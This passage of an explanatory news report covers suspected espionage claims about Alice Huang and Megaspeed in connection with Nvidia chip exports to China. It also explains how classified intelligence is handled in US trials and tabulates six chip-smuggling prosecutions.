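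The agencies reportedly agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether they showed that Chinese intelligence had recruited her. A businesswoman who met an intelligence officer and later passed on gossip about a chief executive could be an agent carrying out instructions, or someone with interests in China helping officials she didn't dare offend. Chinese law requires citizens to assist the intelligence services, so cooperation alone doesn't show that she was recruited. Analysts would look for signs that she was taking direction, such as payments, secret means of contact, or a task followed by a report on it.

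One public fact fits both readings. Teter told lawmakers on 2 December that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job in government relations for Nvidia in China and did not get it. A spy service would value someone in that post. But Megaspeed says she had left the company in August 2025, and she may simply have wanted work.

Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that investigators had not reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he did not believe she was a spy and that he had given her no sensitive information. China denies the espionage claims. No prosecutor has charged her or Megaspeed.

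Officials restricted access to the reports and reportedly did not share them with Congress. On 12 November, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer was still asking what President Trump had known when he invited Jensen Huang onto his plane during a visit to Beijing earlier in the year. Representative Gregory Meeks wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. Officials had a reason to stay silent, because a warning to Nvidia could have reached the person under suspicion through the company's chief executive. They could still have briefed Nvidia's board or security staff, or the small group of congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence.

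The export decision didn't have to wait until the espionage question was settled. Sending a server to China without a licence is illegal whether a spy or a broker arranged it, and the Entity List rule relies only on the risk of diversion.

### Why a secret report rarely reaches a jury

An intelligence report usually repeats what an unnamed person said or what an analyst concluded. A jury can't question that person, and American defendants have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. An intercepted call is better evidence because prosecutors can play it, but they have to prove who was speaking. If the call came from foreign-intelligence surveillance, the government must also notify the defendant, who can challenge the surveillance's legality, and the agency may lose the source.

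Prosecutors can't avoid the problem just by leaving the secrets out. They must give the defence any material evidence that helps the accused, and this can include files held by an intelligence agency that worked on the case. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs what happens if those files are secret:

1. Prosecutors show the judge the documents in private and ask to remove passages, or to give the defence a summary instead.
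2. If the defence wants to use classified material at trial, it must say so beforehand, and the judge decides in a closed hearing what is relevant.
3. The judge can accept a summary only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence.
4. If the judge orders disclosure and the attorney general refuses, the judge can strike a witness's testimony or dismiss the charges.

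If Alice Huang were charged with acting as a Chinese agent, prosecutors might have to disclose the dispute among the agencies, because an analyst's written opinion that the facts don't show recruitment would help her defence. A charge over servers would raise fewer difficulties, though a jury would hear that Nvidia says it found substantially all of the chips.

Proving a link to a foreign government is also hard when the evidence isn't secret. In August 2026 a federal judge in California acquitted a former Google engineer of espionage charges but upheld his conviction for stealing trade secrets. The judge called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found that the evidence did not prove he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

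Investigators use intelligence to find ordinary records. The Los Angeles Times reports that the indictment of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, relies on bank records, emails and a packing list. A bank employee can confirm the transfers, and nobody has to explain how agents first heard of Lui.

Courts can exclude ordinary evidence too. EconoTimes reports that a court excluded key evidence in one of five chip prosecutions, but it doesn't identify the case or the judge's reason. Judges commonly exclude evidence because agents searched without a valid warrant or questioned a suspect improperly. Chip cases have the added difficulty that many of the documents belong to freight companies in Malaysia or Hong Kong, and prosecutors need someone from the company to certify that the records are genuine. The government can appeal against an exclusion before trial, which may add months. BIS can generally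 still consider the excluded documents when deciding on a licence or a listing.

### The prosecutions so far

In their joint statement of November 2026, the departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but did not link any of them to Megaspeed. The six cases below have 16 individual defendants, or 17 with the company Hao Global, so they are probably the ones the departments meant.

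| Case | Charges made public | Defendants | Known pleas and sentences, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | 2 people | Probably the source of a June 2026 sentence of a year and a day |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | 4 people | None named |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | December 2025 | 3 people, 1 company | Alan Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong pleaded not guilty |
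| Super Micro servers, New York | March 2026 | 3 people | Willy Sun pleaded guilty; Wally Liaw pleaded not guilty; Steven Chang is at large in Taiwan |
| 750 servers for Thailand | March 2026 | 3 people | None named |
| Earthmade, California | October 2026 | 1 person | No conviction |

EconoTimes mentions judgments as well as guilty pleas but doesn't say whose, so the last column may be incomplete. The EconoTimes total of 14 defendants covers five cases. Other tallies are lower because they leave out more cases.

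The ALX case most resembles the early stages of the Megaspeed inquiry. Officials could not find the supposed recipient of a $28.4 million shipment in Singapore, according to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*. That and the payments from China were enough to bring charges. Megaspeed, by contrast, is a real company with offices, warehouses and paying customers, so prosecutors would have to trace particular servers to China.

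The money totals are less reliable than the counts of people. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds up four cases to get roughly $974 million in diverted chips and servers. That sum includes the full $160 million for Operation Gatekeeper, about three times the estimated value of the chips that reached China. For the Tampa case, it counts payments received instead of goods. Commerce claims that penalties in export cases have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration, but RedState notes that it gave no figures. The Applied Materials and Cadence settlements, neither of which involved smuggled AI chips, would account for much of any increase.

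Prosecutors elsewhere have charged nearly as many people. Singapore's Aperia case has five people and six companies as defendants, and Taiwan's Keelung case has nine defendants. Some defendants are hard to bring to court. Chang, for example, lives in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

Even a successful prosecution takes years. The Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express, almost four years before the date set for Sun's sentencing.
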